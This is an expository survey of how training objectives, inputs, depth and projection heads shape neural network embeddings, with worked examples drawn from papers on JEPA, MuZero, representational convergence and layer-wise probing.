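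Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the components that explain most of the pixel variance in a dataset of small photographs are also the most useful for classification. A classifier reached 45% accuracy when trained on images that kept only the leading components, which accounted for 90% of the variance, and 55% when trained on images that kept only the trailing components, which accounted for 20%. Autoencoders learned the leading components much earlier in training. The mismatch between explaining pixel variance and helping classification was smaller for images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, where most of the pixel variation comes from the object.

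A large enough embedding has room for both kinds of detail, but low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a classifier can easily use the useful detail. Balestriero and LeCun trained two autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, one with an additional loss for predicting the labels. The two had the same reconstruction error on new images, but classifiers using their embeddings differed widely in accuracy. In some cases, one classifier reached 50% and the other almost 90%.

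Masked autoencoders make the task harder by hiding patches of the image and training the network to fill them in. According to Balestriero and LeCun, masking raises accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from about 50% to 74%. The best patch size depends on the dataset, and for some simple images masking makes the embeddings worse. In their linear theory, adding random noise of equal strength to every pixel doesn't help.

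### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

Joint-embedding methods train a network to predict the embedding of one view of an image from that of another, without reproducing the pixels. The simplest loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings. An encoder that maps every image to the same point would have zero loss, so these methods need a way to prevent this collapse. Contrastive losses use the other images in the batch. Van Assel and colleagues instead require every direction of the embedding to have the same variance. For linear networks, they exactly solve both the joint-embedding problem with this constraint and the reconstruction problem.

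Their solutions are simple if the features vary independently. Let v be a feature's variance across images and a the variance that augmentation adds to it. Reconstruction keeps the features with the largest v/√(v + a), and joint embedding keeps those with the largest v/(v + a). The values of v and a in this example are invented:

| Feature | v | a | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
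| Background | 100 | 100 | 7.07 | 0.50 |
| Object's shape | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Faint camera noise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If an embedding has room for only one feature, either background or shape, reconstruction keeps the background and joint embedding keeps the shape. Reconstruction would keep the shape only if augmentation added a variance of more than 10,900 to the background, whereas 10 is enough for joint embedding. If the choice is between shape and faint camera noise, reconstruction keeps the shape, but joint embedding keeps the noise because no augmentation disturbs it. Joint embedding is therefore better when irrelevant features are strong, and reconstruction is better when they are weak and nobody knows which augmentations would remove them.

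Equal noise doesn't help an autoencoder because, in the formula, the features with the largest v still come first when a is the same for every feature. More data doesn't correct a bad choice of augmentations in either method, whereas a classifier with enough labelled examples learns to ignore irrelevant features even if the augmentations are badly chosen.

The reconstruction loss leaves distances and angles between embeddings largely undetermined, because a decoder can undo any invertible stretching of the embedding space. The joint-embedding loss does determine them, because its solution is fixed up to a rotation, which preserves distances and angles.

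Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks by degrading ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise and blur. Between the mildest and most severe settings, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. The comparison supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the methods differ in other ways too, and BYOL also used a different architecture.

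*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that if the later tasks are unknown, embeddings should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. One reason is that linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes them recover less of a signal along a low-variance direction. With a penalty of 0.1, a probe recovers a fraction v/(v + 0.1) of a signal along a direction with variance v. If two directions have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the probe recovers 0.95 of the signal along the first and 0.50 along the second. If both variances are 1, it recovers 0.91 along each, so no task does badly.

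LeJEPA's loss pulls the embeddings of an image's views towards their average and adds a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the batch of embeddings onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. Collapsed embeddings would fail this test, so LeJEPA needs none of the special training procedures that earlier methods used to prevent collapse. Balestriero and LeCun trained one large image model this way on ImageNet, and a linear probe on its embeddings reached 79% accuracy.

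Das and Chaudhari (2026) report in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA's embeddings do not form a round cloud. One cause is that SIGReg is a weak test. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that used only 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to make SIGReg as small as possible. 90% of these batches passed the test as isotropic.

The other cause is a conflict within the loss. If an image's views have embeddings of length ρ and their directions disagree by an amount D, the term that pulls them together adds ρ²D to the loss. Suppose D is 0.1 for a clear image and 0.4 for an ambiguous one, and one embedding must have length 1 and the other length 2. The two images add a total of 0.8 if the clear image has the longer embedding and 1.7 if the ambiguous one does. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian, length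 is independent of direction.

Das and Chaudhari think this dependence is useful. On 100 ImageNet classes, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy. A stricter penalty that also enforced independence gave 80.0%, and removing the independence requirement from that penalty raised accuracy to 81.0%. They also point out that the original argument concerns the worst possible task, while real tasks tend to depend on some directions more than others.

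### Reward and MuZero's hidden state

A network that learns to play a game can learn embeddings shaped by reward. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games with a model that it learns from play. An encoder turns the observed position into a hidden state s₀. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the predicted reward and the next hidden state. A third network takes each hidden state and predicts a value v, which estimates the future reward, and a policy p, which gives a probability for each move. MuZero plans by applying the second network repeatedly to try out sequences of moves.

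Training follows a sequence of moves from a recorded game for several steps and adds up three errors at each step k:

L = Σₖ [error(reward rₖ) + error(value vₖ) + error(policy pₖ)] + weight decay

MuZero's reward target is the reward that actually followed. Its value target is the final result in board games and an estimate based on later rewards in Atari games. Its policy target is the share of its search that went to each move when it played the game. No term in the loss trains the network to reconstruct the board from the hidden state, or to make the hidden state after an imagined move match the encoding of the real position after that move.

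Noughts and crosses shows what such a loss allows. Here are two positions with X to play, written row by row with a dash for the empty square:

XOX / XOO / OX–
XXO / OOX / XO–

The two positions differ in six of their eight filled squares. But in both, X has only one move, and it leads to a draw, so the reward, value and policy are the same. The network could give both positions the same hidden state without raising the loss, though the loss doesn't force it to.

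Minimizing the same loss can also require information that a picture of the board lacks. A chess diagram doesn't show whether the king has moved, but castling is illegal if it has. When castling matters to the outcome, two positions that look identical have different values and different best moves, so accurate predictions require different hidden states.

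## How much of an embedding is due to the objective?

Networks trained with different objectives usually also differ in their data, architecture and training settings, so comparing them can't show how much the objective contributed. A cleaner experiment keeps everything else the same and changes only the answers the network is trained to give.

### The same pictures, different questions

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, did this with simple pictures of a heart that varied in scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Three networks each learned to classify a different property of the heart (scale, horizontal position or vertical position) into one of four ranges. All three had the same layers, number of outputs and amount of training.

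To find out what a hidden layer responded to, Krishnagopal changed one factor at a time in 600 pictures, for example by making every heart slightly larger, and measured how the spread of the embeddings changed. The spread is the covariance matrix ρ of the activations, divided by the total variance. Along its principal components, this matrix has each component's share of the variance, λᵢ, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sensitivity to a factor a is

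F_a = 2 Σᵢⱼ (∂ρᵢⱼ/∂a)² / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

The division gives more weight to changes in components with little variance. A change in the share of a component with 20% of the variance counts four times as much as the same change in one with 80%. Some factors alter more pixels than others, so Krishnagopal measured sensitivity per unit of change in the pixels.

Each network was most sensitive to the factor it was trained to output. That factor accounted for 100.0% of the sensitivity in the network for scale, 72.4% in the one for horizontal position and 72.8% in the one for vertical position. In a simpler test, the input was eight random numbers, and only the signs of the first two determined the class. These two numbers accounted for 22% of the sensitivity before training, close to the 25% expected if all eight counted equally, and for 93% afterwards.

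The measure compares only the spread of the embeddings, so it can miss information they contain. If moving every heart to the left shifted all the embeddings by the same vector, their spread would stay the same and the sensitivity would be zero, even though a linear probe could easily recover the position. The figure of 1.000 therefore doesn't mean that the scale network's embeddings contain no information about position.

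### Eight classes or a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied the number of classes a network had to sort the same million or so ImageNet photographs into. They took the labels from the embeddings of an already trained network. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first principal component gives two classes, splitting them again along the second gives four, and six splits give 64. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels and compared them with networks that had the same architecture and settings but were trained on ImageNet's own 1,000 labels.

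To compare the networks with brains, they measured how dissimilar the responses to each pair of images were, once in the network's activations and once in the brain recordings. The dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities, so it depends on which pairs are more alike than others, not on how much more alike they are.

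Networks trained on as few as eight classes fit activity in high-level visual cortex as well as or better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, both in recordings from two macaques and in brain scans of eight people. With a second method, which fits a weighted sum of the network's activations to each point in the human brain scans, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class networks with eight classes and matched them with 32. In early visual areas, training made little difference, and in the first visual area of the macaques the untrained network had the highest score.

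The advantage was clearer for human judgments of similarity. About 12,000 people had picked the odd one out of three objects, 4.7 million times in all. The eight-class network matched these judgments better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also scored higher overall than every pretrained model in the comparison, including some trained on far more images. Even coarse networks trained on 10,000 photographs did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

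Neural collapse may explain part of this, because it spaces all classes equally, however similar they are. With eight labels, most dog breeds probably share a class. People's judgments also follow broad groups, such as animals, food and vehicles.

The choice of classes matters more than their number. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same splitting procedure to raw pixels, the classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast, and networks trained on them matched high-level cortex less well than an untrained network did. Classes from the WordNet hierarchy had to be finer than those from embeddings. Networks trained on WordNet classes matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network did with ten or more classes, but matched cortex better only with 57. A network trained on eight hand-defined classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor,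 matched cortex as well as the 1,000-class network did and matched human judgments better.

A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits, but the networks used to split the photographs into labeled groups had much more detailed training. One had learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and another, CLIP, from matching images to text. The handmade classes don't depend on such a network, but they start from distinctions that people already make.

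### What the loss leaves open

Networks can also differ in ways that their losses barely constrain. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested 26 pretrained image networks with query pictures, such as a circle to the left of a square. Each network had to find the picture with the same shapes in the same places, but in different colours, among others with the same shapes arranged differently.

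Several common objectives encourage embeddings to spread evenly through the space. Across the 26 networks, two measures of this evenness had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.11 with accuracy. Accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with the effective number of independent directions in which the embedding moves when the pixels change slightly. Chung and Kim argue that most losses constrain how the embeddings of a whole dataset are arranged but do little to constrain how each embedding responds to small changes in its input.

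The paper attributes the differences in this response to the training objectives, but its comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. The three most accurate networks, with 34% to 45% correct, were the only ones that used the ResNet-50 architecture. Accuracy also varied among four sizes of DINOv2, which share an objective, from 19.6% to 30.2%, and the largest was the least accurate.

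### Inputs count as well as targets

The inputs already have a geometry before training starts, and some of it survives. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much in a case with two concepts, shape and colour. The average embeddings of the four kinds of object are

red square: m + a + b + d
red circle: m − a + b − d
blue square: m + a − b − d
blue circle: m − a − b + d

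Here a is the part that depends on shape, b the part that depends on colour, and d the part that depends on the combination of the two. The step from circle to square is 2(a + d) for red objects and 2(a − d) for blue ones, so d is what prevents the two steps from being parallel. If a and d are at right angles, the cosine between the steps is

(|a|² − |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |d|²/|a|².

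For example, if a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 0.5), the noise ratio ν is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.6. The inputs and targets have their own noise ratios, νₓ and ν_y.

Yang and colleagues solve the training of a linear network with one hidden layer exactly, assuming that the readout is always the best one for the current embeddings. Let λ be the embedding's variance along one of the parts, and λₓ and λ_y the variances of the inputs and targets along the same part. Late in training, λ grows at a rate proportional to λₓλ_y/λ. Its square therefore grows in proportion to λₓλ_y, and λ itself in proportion to √(λₓλ_y). Dividing the result for d by the result for a gives the final noise ratio, s = √(νₓν_y), and the final cosine is

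(1 − s) / (1 + s).

For inputs with a noise ratio of 0.25, whose own cosine is 0.6, the targets have this effect:

| Target noise ratio | s | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the targets are simply the shape and the colour, their noise ratio is 0, and the steps become parallel whatever the inputs look like. Next-token prediction has noisier targets, because the token that occurs is only one of several that could have occurred. Clean inputs can make up for this, since inputs and targets have the same role in the formula.

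As a network gets deeper, the targets influence its last hidden layer more and the inputs influence it less. In a linear network with L hidden layers of equal strength, the final noise ratio in the last hidden layer is νₓ to the power 1/(L + 1) times ν_y to the power L/(L + 1). With three hidden layers instead of one, the cosine in the first row of the table drops from 0.33 to 0.17, closer to the targets' cosine of 0.

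The activation function also matters, because ReLU embeddings depend more on the inputs and less on the targets than linear ones do. In a linear network, targets with a noise ratio of 0 always lead to a cosine of 1. In a ReLU network, under some simplifying assumptions, they do so only if the inputs' noise ratio is 1 or less. If the inputs vary mostly with the combination of shape and colour, the steps can even point in opposite directions.

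In the linear network, the size of the starting weights affects the cosine during training but not its final value. If the weights start small and s is below 1, the cosine rises above its final value and can stay near 1 for a long time. In practice, training may stop during this period, so two networks with the same data, loss and architecture can end up with different geometry. Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes also reached a higher maximum cosine when their weights started smaller, and a higher final cosine when they had more layers.

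### Equal use, unequal space

Suppose the targets depend equally on shape and colour, but shape accounts for 16 times as much of the variance in the inputs. Under the growth rule, early growth is proportional to λₓλ_y, so the network learns shape first. With enough training it also predicts colour almost perfectly, but shape still has √16 = 4 times as much variance in the embedding as colour, or 80% of their combined variance. A principal component analysis would therefore rank shape far above colour, although the targets depend on both equally.

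More complex features also take longer to learn. In another of Krishnagopal's experiments, the input was ten random numbers, and the network had to classify whether the number of positive values among the first k was odd or even. For k = 1, networks reached 75% accuracy after about two passes through the data on average. For k = 2, 3 and 4, they needed about 23, 32 and 175 passes. So a network that has to compute both simple and complex features will probably encode the simple ones first, and may encode only those if training stops early.

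The embeddings also took a less direct route to their final arrangement when k was larger. Krishnagopal divided the distance the embeddings travelled during training by the distance between their start and finish, and found a ratio of 1.01 for k = 1 and 4.18 for k = 4. In a related set of tasks, the route varied between networks that differed only in their random seed, which set the data and the starting weights. Networks with less direct routes changed more when training continued, even after allowing for task difficulty.

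### Do capable models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input. Their evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. The more capable language models matched the vision models more closely.

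Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares them and traces much of the disagreement to how each study measured similarity.

Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between two models. For each item, they found the k items with the nearest embeddings in each model and calculated what fraction the two sets share. The score is the average over all items. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses every pair of items. For each model, one subtracts the average embedding and makes a table of the dot products of all pairs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long list.

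The two measures can give opposite answers. Here three invented models place eight words on a line:

| | cat | dog | rose | tulip | car | bus | cup | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 24 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 24 |

Models A and B both separate living things from objects, but every word has a different nearest neighbour. Their overlap at k = 1 is 0, and their CKA is 0.98. Model C keeps every nearest neighbour from model A but puts the vehicles next to the animals and the flowers next to the crockery. The overlap of A and C is 1, and their CKA is 0.09. (With a single coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' positions.)

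### Larger sets of images

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with many more images. The overlap between vision and language models fell sharply unless k grew in proportion to the number of images, and they concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

Shi and colleagues found the same fall. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models dropped from 9.1% for 256 images to 0.85% for 16,384. But the comparison is much finer in the larger set, where ten neighbours are the nearest 0.06% of images rather than the nearest 3.9%. Those percentages are also the overlaps expected by chance between unrelated models, so the measured overlap rose from about 2.3 times chance to 14 times. At set sizes where 10 and 100 neighbours made up the same fraction of the images, the median overlaps were within 4% of each other.

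How quickly the overlap falls as the number of images grows also indicates whether two models share close neighbours or only broader groups. Each doubling lowered the overlap by about a third when a vision model was paired with a language model, and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. For pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed, it fell by less than 1%. Networks trained in the same way therefore share close neighbours, while vision and language models share mainly broader groups. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because vision and language models are also trained on different data.

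### Allowing for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared each score with the score the same models get when images and captions are paired at random. After this correction, neighbour overlap still grew with the size of the language model, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. They concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

For m items, the overlap expected by chance between two sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(m − 1) in every model. Chance-level CKA is √(D_A D_B)/(m − 1), where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two sets of embeddings. With 1,024 items, this is about 0.01 if both effective dimensions are 10 and about 0.1 if both are 100. Correcting CKA for chance can therefore lower the scores of larger models more, simply because their embeddings vary in more directions.

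Gröger and colleagues also took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it. Shi and colleagues show that the threshold c for this highest score follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level. The corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if this is negative. Suppose that a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.25. The large model has the higher raw score, but the corrected scores are 0.22 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one. Something similar happened in three of four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

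| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When Shi and colleagues used only the middle layer or only the last layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The loss of the trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence, but the evidence in favour is weak too. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each in this test, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how the activations are prepared. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, and fell without clipping.

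Shi and colleagues recorded many of their predictions before running the tests, and some of these predictions were wrong. They expected the correction to lower the trend in Pythia by at least 0.10, but it did not. They also expected the trend in LLaMA-1 to keep its sign if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed to −0.88.

You and colleagues disputed the claim that only local neighbourhoods converge. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. The trees of different models became more alike as model size increased, which they took as evidence that global structure converges too. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In model A above, four of the seven links are nearest-neighbour links. In Shi and colleagues' tests with vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links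 made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. The models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

### When the objective changes only the scale

Two models could also agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens with two contrastive losses in a simplified setting. InfoNCE fits similarities to the PMI of two views, whereas a variant called the spectral contrastive loss fits the same ratio without the logarithm. A squared distance D under InfoNCE then becomes

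2(1 − exp(−D/2τ))

under the spectral loss. With a temperature τ of 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Every item keeps the same neighbours, but CKA falls below 1.

In simulations of this setting, 94 of 96 pairs of learners ranked all the distances among eight test items in the same order once each learner had about 17 billion examples. But when Shi and colleagues trained real image networks with the two losses on 500,000 small pictures, all 64 pairs differed even in which pictures were neighbours. After the best straight-line fit between the two sets of distances, a curve that preserves their order removed only 15% of the remaining difference, where the theory predicts 100%. For pretrained vision and language models, such a curve explained at most about 0.1% of the difference. These models therefore differ in which items they represent as more alike, not just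 in how far apart they place them.

For networks trained with the same objective, the theory was wrong in the other direction, predicting more disagreement than there was. It starts from a linear autoencoder, where many coordinate systems give the same loss. In simulations without weight decay, no two runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however much data they had. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Shi and colleagues then trained image networks with a linear readout and predicted that, without weight decay, separate runs would often disagree about neighbours. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed within the tolerance the researchers had set in advance.

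## Why does the choice of layer matter?

A network with 32 layers computes 32 different embeddings of the same input. The first embeddings stay close to the input, and the last ones are organized around the output that the loss measures. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layers before it, but a later layer can make some of that information easier to extract. The XOR network shows both effects. The table lists the properties a linear probe can detect at each stage.

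| Property | Input | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input is 1 | yes | no | no |
| Both inputs are 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Exactly one input is 1 | no | yes | yes |

The last row is the task the model was trained on. The other two properties disappear as the input passes through the layers, so the best layer depends on which property one wants to read.

### Early measurements

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe on each layer of image classifiers. The classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The loss requires the classes to be separable only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio describe the gradual rise before it as an indirect consequence. The networks were trained for a single task, so the result doesn't show which layer is best for a different one.

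*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tested how general layers are by moving them between networks. In this method, as described in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), researchers copy the first n layers of a network trained on task A into a new network, give the remaining layers random weights and train the new network on task B. The better the new network performs, the more general the copied layers are. First layers trained on photographs nearly always contain detectors for edges and patches of colour, whatever the task. Later layers were more specialised, and they transferred less well the more the two tasks differed, but even layers from a very different task could work better than random ones.

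Yosinski and colleagues found a second, unexpected cause of poor transfer. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and separating them breaks up a joint computation that further training may not restore. A drop in performance after copying a layer therefore does not prove that its features are specialised.

### Middle layers of language models

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several kinds of language model, including Pythia and Llama 3, which process text from left to right; BERT, which processes it in both directions; and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. It tested every layer's output as a text embedding on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often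 about halfway through the network.

To explain this, they measured how spread out the token vectors of a text are at each layer. One makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens, finds its eigenvalues and divides each by their total to get shares pᵢ. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Four tokens with equally long vectors at right angles have four shares of ¼ and an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If all four vectors are the same, there is one share of 1 and the entropy is 0. In Pythia, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and dropped further as training went on. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression that removes noise and keeps what matters, and they attribute it to left-to-right prediction.

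The entropy measures how many directions the vectors use, though, and vectors that use few directions can still differ in every detail of the input. The middle layers of BERT and Mamba also did better than their last ones, but BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little, so a dip in entropy can't be the general reason middle layers do better. In Pythia, the entropy and six related measures correlated strongly with task performance across layers. But neighbouring layers are similar, so many quantities that change smoothly with depth would correlate with performance in a single model.

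A language model's last-layer vectors are a poor guide for search because the model uses them to predict the next token, and texts with similar meanings may continue differently.

### Where in the layer?

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage in nine newer language models with one to twelve billion parameters. They trained linear probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

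A transformer block adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The block normalises a copy of the vector, passes it through attention and adds the result to the stream. It then normalises a copy of the new total, passes it through a small feedforward network and adds that result. Earlier comparisons had used only the stream at the end of each block. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places in every block, and the best for language models was usually the output of the second normalisation.

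The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four of the nine models. The last column gives the best accuracy from all the places tested.

| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

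Moving to 60% depth while staying in the residual stream gained about half a point on average across the nine models, but made the smallest Llama worse. Moving to the second normalisation as well gained 2.4 points. The last column slightly overstates how well the middle layers perform, because the researchers chose the best place after seeing the test results, and the best of many candidates can never score below the baseline.

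Normalisation may help because Odonnat and colleagues turned each text into one vector by averaging its token vectors. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 10), the average is (0.5, 5), and the first token has little effect on it. If both vectors have length 1, the average is (0.5, 0.5).

The tasks may account for part of the difference from the 2025 results. Clustering compares distances between embeddings directly, so a few directions with large but irrelevant variation can distort the clusters, whereas a linear probe can learn to give them little weight. A last layer that clusters poorly may therefore still be good enough for a probe.

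### The same pattern in images

Meta's Perception Encoder is a vision network with 50 layers, trained with a contrastive loss to match images and videos to their captions. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, tested its layers on many tasks and found the best one at a different depth for each. Estimating depth in a photograph worked best from layer 39, labelling every pixel from layer 44 and answering questions about an image from layer 47. For tracking, which here meant following an object through a video by matching similar patches, they compared it with two other networks:

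| Network | Training | Best layer | Score there | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | matching images to text | 32 of 50 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| AIMv2-3B | captioning | 13 of 24 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | images without text | 40 of 40 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

A model's last layer does well when the task resembles the training objective. DINOv2's objective involves the details of image patches, and its last layer is the best for tracking, but a middle layer is best for answering questions about images.

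Bolya and colleagues explain why tracking performance peaks at layer 32 of the Perception Encoder. Up to that layer, each patch attends mainly to nearby patches. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly become "global tokens" that every other patch attends to. This helps with tasks that concern the whole image, but it blurs the differences between patches, which tracking relies on.

They then changed the objective, and the best layer changed too. They attached the encoder to a language model and trained both to predict text about images. Afterwards the last layer was the best one in every category they tested, including finding the object that a phrase describes, although the new training data contained no examples of that task. The middle layers already had this ability, and the new loss trained the network to preserve it through the last layer. In a second experiment, they trained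 the last layer to reproduce the original network's layer 41 and to match patch similarities derived from a model that outlines objects. The best layer for tracking moved from 32 to 50, and the score rose to 61.5.

Testing only the last layer can also hide progress. Improvements to the contrastive training raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost 10 points, while the last layer's score stopped improving after the first few changes. Bolya and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers concluded that contrastive training doesn't scale to such tasks.

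### Exceptions

Skean and colleagues reported that four of the five vision networks they tested don't follow the pattern. In those four, which include DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels (ViT), accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best in the middle. It predicts image patches in sequence, as a language model predicts tokens, and they concluded that this sequential prediction explains the difference.

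But they tested these networks only on ImageNet. Odonnat and colleagues used 18 sets of images and 15 networks, and found that the answer depends on how far the images are from the training data. For a mid-sized DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, nothing beat the last layer's output on pictures of flowers or pets. On quick line drawings another place in the network was 7 points better. The sequential networks in this test, AIMv2, gained less from a better choice of place than ViT did, 1.8 points on average against 4.4. (AIMv2 had also seen more training data, and gains were smaller in networks that had.)

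Two further tests support the explanation that the best layer depends on how far the test data is from the training data. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with added noise, blur or snow. The stronger the corruption, the earlier the best layer was. They also trained one network further on new images that differed strongly from its original data. Before this training, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. Afterwards, it rose steadily towards the last layer.

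For images, the place within the block mattered more than the depth. In 65% of the 270 combinations of network and dataset, the best place was inside the feedforward network, just after its non-linear function. The vector there generally has more coordinates than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more features to use.

### Why contrastive models discard their last layers

People who train image networks with contrastive losses usually plan for this problem by adding layers that they later discard. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR's encoder turns each view of an image into an embedding h. A small network called a projection head then turns h into a vector z, and the loss compares only the z vectors. After training, users keep h and discard the head. Linear classifiers did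 more than 10% better with h than with either z or the embeddings of a network trained without a head.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss makes z invariant to the augmentations but makes h less so. To test this, they trained small networks to predict from h or z which augmentation an image had undergone. Both vectors had 2,048 coordinates.

| Alteration to detect | Chance | From h | From z |
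|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Filter that leaves only edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head removes almost everything about rotation. The detectors were nonlinear, so the information is not simply present in a form that a linear probe would miss. Greyscale is an exception because it remained easy to detect from z even though the augmentations altered colours.

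h can keep information that z loses because the gradient reaches h through the head's weights. Suppose h has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and the head computes z = w₁ · shape + w₂ · colour. If the program recolours the views at random, colour makes them harder to match, so training moves w₂ towards zero. The gradient at h is (w₁, w₂) times the gradient at z, so once w₂ is zero, the colour coordinate receives no gradient. Without the head, training would remove colour from h, as with the red and blue balls.

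This explanation can't be complete. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that even a head with fixed random weights, which can't learn to ignore colour, is better than none. Another proposal is that heads help because they pass on only a few directions of h, so the loss doesn't constrain the others. Against this, *Deciphering the Projection Head* (2023) reports that a fixed head that passes on all directions can also help.

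Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, treat the head as one case of a general mismatch between training and later use. They measured gaps of up to about 30 percentage points on ImageNet between the encoder's output and the end of the head. To test whether a better-matched objective would close the gap, they kept SimCLR's loss but paired different photographs of the same class instead of two views of one photograph. The end of the head then did much better than the encoder's output on ImageNet classification. A method that needs no labels, pairing each photograph with its nearest neighbour according to another network, reduced the gap on several tasks.

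The same happens without a contrastive loss. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict the rotation of computer-generated objects. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the position of the lamp was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. Keeping part of the head can also sometimes help. With ordinary SimCLR training, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet, but the first layer of the head was best for satellite images and for a dataset of simple geometric objects.

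### Which embedding?

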